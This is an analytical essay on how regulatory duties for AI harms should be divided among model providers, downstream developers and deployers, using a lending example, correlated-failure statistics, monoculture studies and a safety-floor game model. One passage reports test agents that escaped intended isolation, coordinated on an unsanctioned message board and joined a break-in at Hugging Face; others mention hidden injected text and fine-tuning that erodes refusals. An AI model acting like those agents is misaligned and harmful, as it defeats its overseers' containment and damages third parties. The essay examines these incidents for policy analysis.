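| Biased base model: it rates an application lower when the name suggests a particular ethnic group | The provider in general tests, lenders in their own results | The provider by retraining; software firms and lenders in part, by withholding names | High for the provider, moderate for each lender | Shared |
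| Badly chosen cut-off score: the lender refuses everyone below 75 when 60 would do | The lender | The lender | Low | Lender |
| Poor staff training: loan officers accept every recommendation | The lender | The lender | Moderate and recurring | Lender |
| Missing appeal route: nobody will look again at a refusal | The lender, or its supervisor | The lender | Modest | Lender |

Dangerous capabilities are the clearest case for placing duties on foundation model providers. A lender has no reason to test whether its loan assistant can attack a computer network, and few lenders could do it competently. If a lender did find such a capability, it could stop using the product, but the model would remain available to everyone else.

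It is harder to say who can prevent the biased model's harm. A provider can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the results. That would reveal a general tendency, but it might miss a problem that appears only with one lender's forms or in one region. Withholding names helps less than it seems to, because an address or a first language can reveal much the same thing. If the provider retrains the model, its behaviour may also change for hospitals and employers. It makes sense for the provider to test for general bias and reduce it, and for each lender to test the finished assistant on its own applicants. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports this kind of division by recommending that regulators look at the entire chain of risk in a use, including limits outside the AI system itself.

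When a lender chooses the cut-off score itself, the duty to get it right seems to be the lender's alone, since the provider may not know the cut-off exists. If a software firm ships its assistant with the cut-off already at 75 and sixty lenders never change it, some of that duty should move to the firm, because it can correct all sixty lenders' mistakes with one update. A software firm could also help with inattentive loan officers by hiding the recommendation until they have opened the payslips, though it could not give them enough time to read.

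A lender's appeal route is useful even when the provider caused the fault. If applicants with two jobs can ask a person to recheck their payslips, the lender will correct some of the misreadings and may notice the pattern. The provider is still best able to repair the model, but the lender can limit the harm in the meantime. Giving one party the main duty should therefore not excuse the others from simple precautions.

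The test identifies who could prevent a harm cheaply, but it doesn't ensure that they will. A provider may know about a fault and postpone fixing it because it affects only small customers.

### Three failures in practice

Early in 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in AI system, Grok, to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed. Grok's developer, xAI, first restricted image generation to paying customers and later announced that it would block such edits of real people. The episode became known as the "nudification" scandal, after the apps that do the same thing.

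No bank or hospital was involved, and many of the users intended the harm. Perault had correctly noted that sharing intimate images without consent is an offence whether or not the offender uses AI. But a prosecution comes after the image has spread, and there may be thousands of offenders to find. A safeguard in the product applies to all its users at once, including people the police would never trace. By the sorting test, the main duty clearly belongs with the company that offers the image generator.

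In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for an amendment to the AI Act. According to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), suppliers may not sell such systems in Europe without adequate technical safeguards against creating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December to whoever puts the finished system on the market. For Grok, that is the company that trained the model, but for a nudification app built on someone else's open model, it may be a small firm unknown to the model's provider.

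The iTutorGroup hiring case shows the opposite pattern. The company recruited people in the United States to teach English online. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued it in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way. One of them discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing but settled for $365,000 in 2023.

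The software followed a simple rule and had no foundation model in it, but an employer could give a modern hiring assistant the same instruction in one sentence. A provider might train its model to refuse an openly discriminatory instruction, but a request for "recent graduates" would be much harder to handle, because it is a legitimate requirement for some jobs and a way of excluding older people from others. The employer chose the rule, could see whom it rejected, and could easily have removed it. The settlement also shows that a regulator with authority over deployers can act without knowing how a model works.

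The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI test, so there was no customer to supervise. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face was the victim and had not deployed the agents. Only OpenAI could have isolated them better, watched them more closely or stopped the test in time.

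OpenAI was itself using the agents, and laws against breaking into computers already applied, as a supporter of use-based rules could point out. But those laws operate mainly after a break-in, and no sector regulator had the job of checking OpenAI's test environment beforehand. A rule requiring safety tests before release would not have helped either, since the damage occurred during a test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in UK law. It mentions agents escaping from test environments, without naming the companies, and wants mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. For this category of risk, the developer has to bear the duties because nobody else is present.

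### What a provider cannot decide for its customers

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Zexun Wang (2026) argues that when an agent is about to do something with serious consequences, the organisation that authorises the action and will bear the consequences should usually have the last word. Wang, of the Toronto company Ond Holdings, is not the Wang of Wang, Selbst and colleagues. This argument is why the break-in does not justify having providers also approve what agents do inside other companies.

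In one of Wang's examples, an agent is about to send documents to an outside firm. Whether it should depends on whether the business has approved that recipient, whether the account is corporate or personal, and how sensitive the matter is. The provider sees a request to transfer a file. For a lender, the file might hold an applicant's bank statements and the recipient might be a debt collector. A transfer that was routine could become a breach of confidentiality once the applicant has settled the debt.

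Wang's other examples have the same structure. In one, an agent changes a setting in a live payment system, and the provider cannot tell whether the change is trivial or could stop the company's revenue. In another, a contractor asks for emergency access during an outage, and the provider doesn't know who in the company may grant it. A provider that tried to approve each of these actions would need current knowledge of every customer's contracts, staff and internal rules, and would still be making business decisions for companies whose losses it does not share.

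Wang does not extend the argument to catastrophic risks. A provider may see a dangerous capability long before any customer could, and should be able to withhold the model. Wang also accepts that providers can set minimum safeguards for everyone, which would help customers whose own controls are poor. Under this division, providers limit what a model can do, and deployers decide whether a particular action may go ahead.

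Wang has a stake in this conclusion because the paper promotes Wang's own method, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, for recording and approving what agents do. The paper also scores the two arrangements on six criteria, and deployer oversight comes out ahead on all but early detection of dangerous capabilities. Wang chose both the criteria and the scores, so the result is weak evidence. The examples are more persuasive because they rest on the ordinary fact that a supplier doesn't know its customers' affairs.

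Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang takes this as a reason to give deployers more authority, but it is an equally good reason to demand more of suppliers. The right to approve an action is of little use if the agent describes the action inaccurately. A lender, for example, can decide whether to send the bank statements only if the assistant correctly reports where they are going.

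### How modification blurs the line

So far, the provider has been responsible for the model itself and the deployer for its use. Downstream developers don't fit this division because they can change the model. According to Williams and colleagues, a change can raise risk by weakening the provider's safeguards or by making the model more capable, including at something harmful.

Technical studies that Williams and colleagues review found that further training can accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless. A software firm might fine-tune the model on old loan files and confirm that it now reads payslips better, but never check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Other researchers deliberately weakened safeguards at fairly low cost and with little loss of the model's ability.

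Customers can make a model much more capable with techniques such as teaching it to use new tools or having it choose the best of several answers. In one study, most of the techniques examined raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. A provider's tests of the original model may therefore underestimate what a customer's version can do.

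There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a downstream modification caused a specific injury. They suggest that causation is hard to prove and that news reports seldom mention whether someone had modified the model. Modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion can produce more realistic fake pictures, but Williams and colleagues could not establish that these versions produced the fakes in the news.

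When the software firm modifies the model, every part of the sorting test becomes harder to apply, because neither the firm nor the provider fully understands the modified model. As a workable compromise, the provider could supply a standard set of safety tests, and the firm could run them after each round of fine-tuning. The provider would write the tests only once, and the firm would not need access to the original training data.

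Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which a government can combine.

| Policy | What it could involve | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | Registration, tests of the modified model, incident reports | The regulator can act against a risky modification itself | Thousands of varied firms, many of them small, and some without enough access to the model to assess it |
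| Require providers to limit the risks of modification | Checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, monitoring, safety margins for likely changes | Few firms to supervise, several of which already do some of this | Providers may forbid too much or watch customers too closely, and cannot foresee every change |
| Add no new regulation | Voluntary guidance, or clearer rules on compensation | Quick and flexible, with little burden | Firms may ignore guidance, and courts act only after harm |

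They recommend issuing guidance immediately. They also recommend that any government regulating providers require them to consider how customers might modify the model. A provider would have to identify which modifications could raise the risk to an unacceptable level and add safeguards where feasible. They prefer to start with providers because providers generally have the money and expertise, and because this keeps the number of regulated firms small. It also keeps providers answerable for foreseeable changes.

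Williams and colleagues would place direct duties on downstream developers only if other measures proved insufficient. Governments would first investigate harms involving foundation models and find out how many came from modified versions. If enough did, despite the guidance and the duties on providers, a law could cover a downstream developer that meets two conditions. It must have modified a model that the law already regulates, and it must either have knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or have another reason to believe that its modification could create an unacceptable risk. A warning from the provider or a very large amount of further training could be such a reason. EU law has its own threshold at which a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider.

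A firm that met both conditions would have to register with the authority and describe what it had changed and why. It would also have to show that the risk was still acceptable, or reduce it, for example by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted setting. Most software firms selling loan assistants would probably never meet the conditions, but a firm that deliberately removed safeguards so its assistant would answer anything would meet them immediately.

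Under this order of priorities, a regulator that discovers a dangerous modification before the reserve duties exist may have no direct power over the firm that made it. The regulator would have to ask the provider to cut off access, which is possible when the model runs on the provider's own service but not when the model is open. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed duties on providers would be impractical for open models, so the case for bringing the reserve duties into force early is strongest for those models.

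## Estimating how many deployers one failure would reach

Whether the provider or the lenders can deal with a fault more cheaply depends partly on how many lenders have it. A supervisor therefore needs an estimate of correlated failure, meaning many deployers failing together, or in the same way, because they share a component.

### Four kinds of correlated failure

| Kind | In the lending example | How it shows | How quickly |
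|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The provider's service stops answering | Error messages on every loan officer's screen | Minutes |
| Faulty update | A new version crashes, or misreads payslips | A crash is obvious; worse readings appear only if someone compares results before and after | Minutes for a crash, days or weeks for worse readings |
| Security breach | An attacker copies applicants' bank statements, or finds hidden text that makes every assistant recommend approval | Stolen data for sale, odd network traffic, a run of bad loans | Often weeks or months |
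| Unnoticed error or bias | The model has always underrated people with two jobs | Comparisons across many lenders | Years, or never |

An outage is disruptive, but everyone knows about it and the damage is mostly delay. An unnoticed error causes no disruption, so nobody looks for a remedy. Fixing one failure can also cause another. Companies that hurry to close a security hole can cause an outage, and an update that fixes one bias can introduce another.

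The number of deployers affected when a shared model fails depends on the type of failure. Suppose 150 of the 400 lenders keep using the old version until they have tested the new one, and 100 lenders have enough trained loan officers to process applications by hand. An outage would interrupt all 400 assistants, but only 300 lenders would have to stop lending. A faulty update would affect 250 lenders at first. An error already in the old version would affect all 400, and the loan officers would be little help unless they read the payslips themselves.

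A count of the provider's customers is therefore only a starting point. An outage would stop fewer lenders than that, but an error might affect more, because lenders that use another provider's model could have the same error.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose each of the 400 lenders has a 1% chance of failing in any month. The average is four failures a month, whether the lenders fail independently or all depend on one component that fails in 1% of months. But the monthly number varies much more when they share the component, because all 400 lenders fail when it does.

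| | Independent failures | One fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in a month | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | About 2 | About 40 |
| Months with no failures | About 2 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
| Months with more than ten failures | About 1 in 370 | 1 in 100 |
| Months in which all 400 fail | Practically none | 1 in 100 |

The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. If failures are independent, it is the square root of 400 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2. If they share a single cause, either none of the 400 deployers fail or all of them do, and the standard deviation is 400 times the square root of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 40.

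Applicants can go to the other 396 lenders when four fail, but they have nowhere to go when all 400 fail. A supervisor who judged the shared arrangement by a few years of records might well prefer it, though, because it looks better in 99 months out of 100.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If n is the number of lenders, p the chance that each fails and ρ the correlation between any two lenders' failures, the variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 2 to about 13. Dividing n by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent lenders that would provide the same diversification, which is about ten for 400 lenders with a correlation of 0.1.

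Spreading the lenders over several providers makes the number affected by failures vary less from month to month. With four providers serving 100 lenders each and failing independently, the standard deviation falls from 40 to 20. Some provider would fail in almost 4% of months instead of 1%, but 300 lenders would normally still be working. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose all 400 lenders at once than to lose 100 more often.

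The calculation is slightly different for errors about individual applicants. Suppose a creditworthy person applies to five lenders, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of such people. All five will reject the same person once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵) if their errors are independent, but once in ten if their errors are identical. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so inspecting the lenders one at a time would not reveal the difference.

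This matters even if the lenders share only some of their errors. If a fifth of each lender's wrongful rejections come from a shared fault, such as misreading one kind of payslip, then all five lenders reject the same 2% of creditworthy applicants. That is about 2,000 times as many as if their errors were independent.

### Shared failures with a known cause

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. Computers that received it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. They included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage its failure would cause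 if its customers run important services.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group of customers first, most other customers could have avoided the failure.

On 20 October 2025, a large cloud outage began in Amazon Web Services' data centres in Northern Virginia. An error in an automated system left the network address of a database service blank, so other programs could not find the database. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but some dependent services needed most of the day to recover. Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 17 million reports about some 3,500 companies. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the UK were among those who had trouble. A bank may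 depend on a distant data centre only because one of its suppliers chose it.

A model provider can fail in much the same way. On 10 June 2025 a routine operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from its network. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers had problems for more than ten hours. Some requests still succeeded, so a loan assistant might have failed on one application and handled the next. Partial failures like this make it hard for a lender to decide when to stop using the assistant and bring in more loan officers. They also make reach hard to measure, since a firm that lost one request in ten may not count itself as affected.

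Switching to another supplier during an outage may be harder than it looks. In February's AI Consortium discussion, recorded by the Bank of England, members worried that computing capacity and specialist expertise are also concentrated, which could limit how firms respond to a disruption. If 300 lenders turned to the same second provider on the same morning, it might not have enough servers, so a contingency plan that would work for one lender could fail when all of them used theirs at once.

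### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures does not prove a shared cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe a run of outages within a single week:

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email, Teams and its AI assistant Copilot | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
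| 13 November | US air traffic, grounded for more than four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and Apple Music | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

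Many people on social media suspected a connection. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a connection or a cyberattack, and Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. An attacker breached an unclassified CIA system around that time, but no public evidence connects the breach to the outages.

Independent failures bunch together more often than most people expect. If 400 independent lenders average four failures a month between them, about one month in twenty would have eight or more. Journalists and the public also pay more attention to small outages after a large one, which makes a cluster look denser than it is.

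There may still have been an indirect link. AI tools had recently helped to find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install patches. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to this patching. Shared pressure to patch quickly could make outages more frequent at many organisations even if they shared no broken component. Switching suppliers would do little to relieve that pressure, because the new supplier would be patching too.

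To establish a common cause, a supervisor would want to know whether the affected lenders used the same model version, whether their problems began when that version arrived, and whether they ended when the provider withdrew it. If lenders that kept the old version had just as many misread payslips, the update is probably not the cause.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The UK regulators' AI surveys also asked financial firms about their suppliers. This table combines the 2024 results from the Bank of England with the 2026 results reported by Wraight and in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

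| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% | 79% |

A high-materiality system is one that the firm itself rates as having a large impact, for example because it affects many customers or the firm's solvency. These systems make up 7% of everything the firms reported, and outside suppliers now provide 53% of them. Third-party, high-materiality systems are therefore still less than 4% of the total, but their number has grown since 2024.

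The comparison between years is rough. According to DIGIT, 196 firms took part in 2026, 105 of them completed the full survey, and the regulators warned against direct comparisons because the respondents and scope had changed. The cloud figures are shares of the supplier relationships that firms reported, so they don't show what share of firms would stop working if one supplier failed. According to Wraight, the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total, and a small lender's suppliers could be quite different.

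Model supply was less concentrated than cloud services in 2024, but the gap was closing. The three model suppliers named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) has more recent international survey data on foundation models. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of 342 financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. Researchers from the Bank for International Settlements observe in the same report that five providers account for over 80% of the models respondents used. The sample is not representative of the whole industry, and CCAF warns against reading its supplier figures as market shares.

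These percentages add up to far more than 100 because many firms use several providers, but that doesn't necessarily mean those firms could switch if one failed. A lender might use OpenAI's model to assess loans and Google's to write marketing emails. It would count as a customer of both, even if it couldn't move its loan assessments to Google's model. A better measure would count the important systems that depend on a given model, including those that use it through a software firm, and exclude any with a tested replacement.

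In the 2026 UK survey, 40% of responding firms rated critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

### Errors that nobody notices

Supplier counts give little information about the fourth kind of failure, where every system is running but many are wrong about the same people. Researchers study it as "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety.

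Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unusual failure. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm but gives both the same ranking. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

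Their explanation starts with a committee that has two posts to fill. After hiring its first choice, the committee can either take the second name on its list or rank the remaining candidates afresh. Under the conditions of the theorem, the fresh ranking gives a better second hire on average, because any mistake in the first list also affects its second name. Two firms that use the same algorithm hire from the same list, so they lose the benefit of a second ranking.

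The rest of the proof concerns how strong a rival each firm faces. At some level of algorithm accuracy, a firm whose rival already uses the algorithm is indifferent between using it too and relying on its own judgement. If both firms relied on their own judgement, each would face a rival less accurate than the algorithm, which would more often leave a good candidate behind. Both would therefore do better than when both use the algorithm. If the algorithm were slightly more accurate, each firm would adopt it, even though both would still do better without it.

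The result has limits, because everyone gains from a shared algorithm if it is accurate enough, and a perfect ranking would give the best possible hires. Lending also differs from the model, because a lender can accept many borrowers and isn't limited to those its rival didn't take. But a second look is still valuable in lending. An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses benefits from applying to another only if the second lender might judge differently.

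Evidence from real decisions was scarce until this year. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games. They cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company trained a model for each client on how at least 50 of that client's employees had played, but twelve of the games were the same for every position.

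Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. The models recommended against about 42% of applications overall. If the ten decisions had been independent and each had that rejection rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. This comparison is crude, since some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They estimate that applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

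The researchers then ran every applicant through every model. Each applicant passed at least one, although some would have had to apply very widely to find it. The models were not built on language models, and a negative recommendation was not always a final rejection. But the arrangement resembles the lending example, in which software firms adapt one base model for different customers. Adapting the model for each customer did not make the decisions independent.

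How much of this is due to algorithms depends on how often human decision-makers reject the same people, and the evidence on that is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The number of universal rejections was very close to what independent decisions by the employers would produce. By contrast, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared dermatologists with AI models on the same skin images and found that the doctors' errors coincided more than the models' did. The difference may arise because some skin conditions are hard for anyone to recognise, whereas employers want different things. Lending is probably between the two, since lenders accept different levels of risk but all want to know who will repay.

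The same study found that when a commercial AI system improved, on average only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that all the other systems got wrong. Better models can therefore lower average error rates while doing little for people whose cases every system gets wrong.

### Whether a different provider's model makes different mistakes

A lender worried about shared errors might switch providers, but how much that would help depends on whether the new provider's model makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share mistakes, using more than 350 language models, two large sets of multiple-choice answers and a set of job applications.

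The study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Excluding correct answers keeps two good models from seeming similar just because both are usually right. On one set, covering 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, covering 349 models, they agreed about 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

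Having the same provider made little difference. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, by about two percentage points in the first set and about seven in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. A lender that switched from one leading model to another might therefore keep many of the old mistakes.

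Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 used the same model, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview and the other 75% would get none. When each employer picked a model at random from a group made by five companies, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With independent rankings, it would have been about 0.3%. Using several models therefore prevented most of the exclusion caused by a single model, but still excluded far more applicants than independent rankings would. Some of that exclusion may be justified, because an applicant can be a poor fit for the job by any standard.

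Monoculture also had a benefit in the simulation. When each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one offer, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model. The applicants at the top of the shared ranking could choose among several offers, and the employers they turned down hired someone else. In lending, a strong applicant might also collect several offers and take the cheapest loan. But lenders don't have to make a fixed number of loans, so applicants lower down can't count on getting the loans that stronger applicants turn down.

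*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines where the similarity comes from. It compares two versions of ten open models, each from a different provider, including Google, IBM and Alibaba. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the provider trained the other further to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for vacancies in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age.

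The share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% with the base versions to 17.3% after the further training. Most of the increased agreement seems to have come from the models matching skills and education to the job better, which employers would welcome. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. After training, the share whom all ten rejected ranged from 12.2% in the least affected demographic group to 21.7% in the most affected. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the exact figures may not hold for the larger ones that lenders typically rent.

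*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests that lenders would gain little from having a second copy of the model check the first. In the study, ten AI agents running on the same model made forecasts whose errors had a correlation of about 0.68. By the formula given earlier, the ten were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. A different model, or a loan officer who hasn't seen the recommendation, is more likely to catch the model's errors.

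All these measurements depend on what the researchers count as independent. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that there is no neutral baseline, and that the result also depends on which models and questions are included. To get the 33% in their first comparison, for example, Kim and colleagues assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting. If one wrong answer is a common misconception, people who have never met would often choose it. The figures are therefore better for comparing arrangements, such as one model against several, than for judging how much correlation is too much.

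The similarity may not be inevitable either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of how far training can keep accurate models from sharing errors, cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. A provider or software firm could in principle choose among them so that the same applicants aren't rejected every time. It has little commercial reason to do so, because each lender buys a model for that model's accuracy and none of them bears the harm from the errors they share.

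### Central repair and uniform rules

A provider whose fault reaches every deployer can usually send the correction to all of them too. If 400 lenders each used a different assistant with its own defects, many small lenders might take months to find and fix theirs. A shared provider can restore the previous version for all of them in minutes and can afford specialists to monitor for faults.

To compare the two arrangements, we can multiply the number of lenders affected by the time each spends without a working assistant. A shared outage that stops 400 lenders for two hours adds up to 800 lender-hours. If assistants fail separately at four small lenders and each lender needs ten days to recover, the total is 960. By that measure the shared system is slightly better, though an outage at every lender at once is harder on applicants who need an answer that day.

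Central repair works best for faults that everyone can see. It also works better for a model that runs on the provider's servers than for one whose weights customers have downloaded, or for software installed on customers' machines, such as CrowdStrike's. Its speed hardly matters for a bias until somebody notices it. If lenders using a model have misread payslips for two years, the provider might correct the model in a day, but the lenders would still have to find the applicants they refused and reconsider their applications.

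Gradual release preserves much of the benefit of a shared supplier while limiting the reach of its mistakes. If the provider sends a new version to 20 lenders first and waits a week, a crash affects 20 lenders instead of 400. A subtle error may still get through unless those lenders compare the new version's readings with the old one's. Gradual release also slows urgent security fixes, so a provider would need an exception for them. But even security software can do great damage when everyone receives an update at once, as happened with CrowdStrike.

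Rules for providers could create a different problem by making models more alike. If every provider had to pass the same bias test, each would have a reason to train for it, and all might miss whatever it left out. The experiment by Bone and colleagues makes this plausible, since training by ten companies with broadly similar aims made their models' decisions more alike. But the experiment did not study regulation, and the models converged without any common rule requiring it.

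The danger of uniformity also depends on what the rule covers. A legislator wants every model to refuse to help an attacker break into a bank, and nobody loses if they all do. Uniformity is more of a concern when models make judgements about people, because a second opinion has value there. A rule that limits wrongful refusals but lets each provider decide how to comply leaves more room for variety than one that prescribes the training data or a published set of test questions. The authority could also change its test cases regularly and keep some of them secret.

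Neither approach would reveal whether different models reject the same people. Finding that out requires running the same test applications through many lenders' assistants and counting the applicants they all refuse. Kim and colleagues point out that existing audit laws, such as New York City's rules on hiring software, require companies to audit their own hiring algorithms. They add that few people have studied errors across models or across firms that share a model. A financial supervisor has authority over all the lenders, so it could run the comparison with a few thousand invented applicants, including some with two jobs.

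## How duties and liability on one side change the other side's effort

If those tests showed that loan assistants misread too many payslips, the supervisor might order the software firms to meet a minimum standard. The provider would then know that the firms had to make up any shortfall, and might put less work into the model.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, to prove that a weak rule that applies only to downstream firms can leave the final product less safe than no rule would.

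### A model of safety floors

The basic model has two companies, a provider and a specialist that adapts the provider's foundation model for one field, as the software firms do for lending. Safety is a single number that starts at zero.

1. The regulator announces a safety floor, the minimum level it requires, for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
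3. The provider invests, which brings safety to β₀.
4. The specialist adds to it, which brings final safety to β₁.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue. If either of them decides to stay out, neither earns anything.

Their payoffs are:

- Provider: δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

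The provider moves first, so it has to predict what the specialist will do. Without a floor, the specialist adds safety until the next small improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, for a total addition of (1 − δ) × r / (2 × c₁). If that would leave the product below the specialist's floor, θ_D, the specialist goes up to the floor instead, but it stays in business only if β₀ is at least θ_D − √((1 − δ) × r × θ_D / c₁), where it breaks even.

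The provider then picks the more profitable of two options, or stays out if neither is profitable. It can invest δ × r / (2 × c₀), its best choice when no floor binds, or it can invest the minimum, which is the higher of its own floor, θ_G, and the least that keeps the specialist in business.

### Working through the numbers

In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the companies split revenue equally whatever the regulator does. Without rules, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

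Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The provider earns 0.1875 if it keeps investing as before and 0.245 if it invests nothing, so it stops investing. The specialist then has to meet the floor by itself, spending 0.49², or 0.2401, of the 0.245 it receives. That leaves it 0.0049, just enough to stay in business. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

A lower floor can do more damage. A provider that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing whenever the floor is above 0.375. With a floor of 0.38, safety would fall to 0.38, almost a quarter below the 0.5 reached without rules. Any floor on the specialist alone between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the provider still earns more by investing. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot lower safety, because it is at least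 as high as the level reached without rules.

| Safety floor | Provider invests up to | Final safety | Provider earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the provider | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
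| 0.5 on the provider and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 1 on the specialist alone achieves as much safety as the pair of floors in the last row. But it leaves the specialist with no profit, and real software firms in that position would probably exit the market.

The pair of floors makes both companies better off than no rules at all, even though neither chose to invest that much on its own. An extra unit of safety earns the two companies 1 in total, but the one that pays for it receives only 0.5, so both invest too little. They could promise each other to invest more, but once the provider had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by investing its usual 0.25 and only 0.25 by keeping its promise. An enforced floor prevents either company from investing less than required. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for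 regulation.

### How far the result carries over to real companies

The result also holds when revenue is split unequally. Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs are quadratic. If the floor is just below the unregulated level, the provider loses very little revenue by letting safety drop to it, but saves much or all of its own spending. The range of harmful floors narrows as the provider's share falls. With a 20% share, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire.

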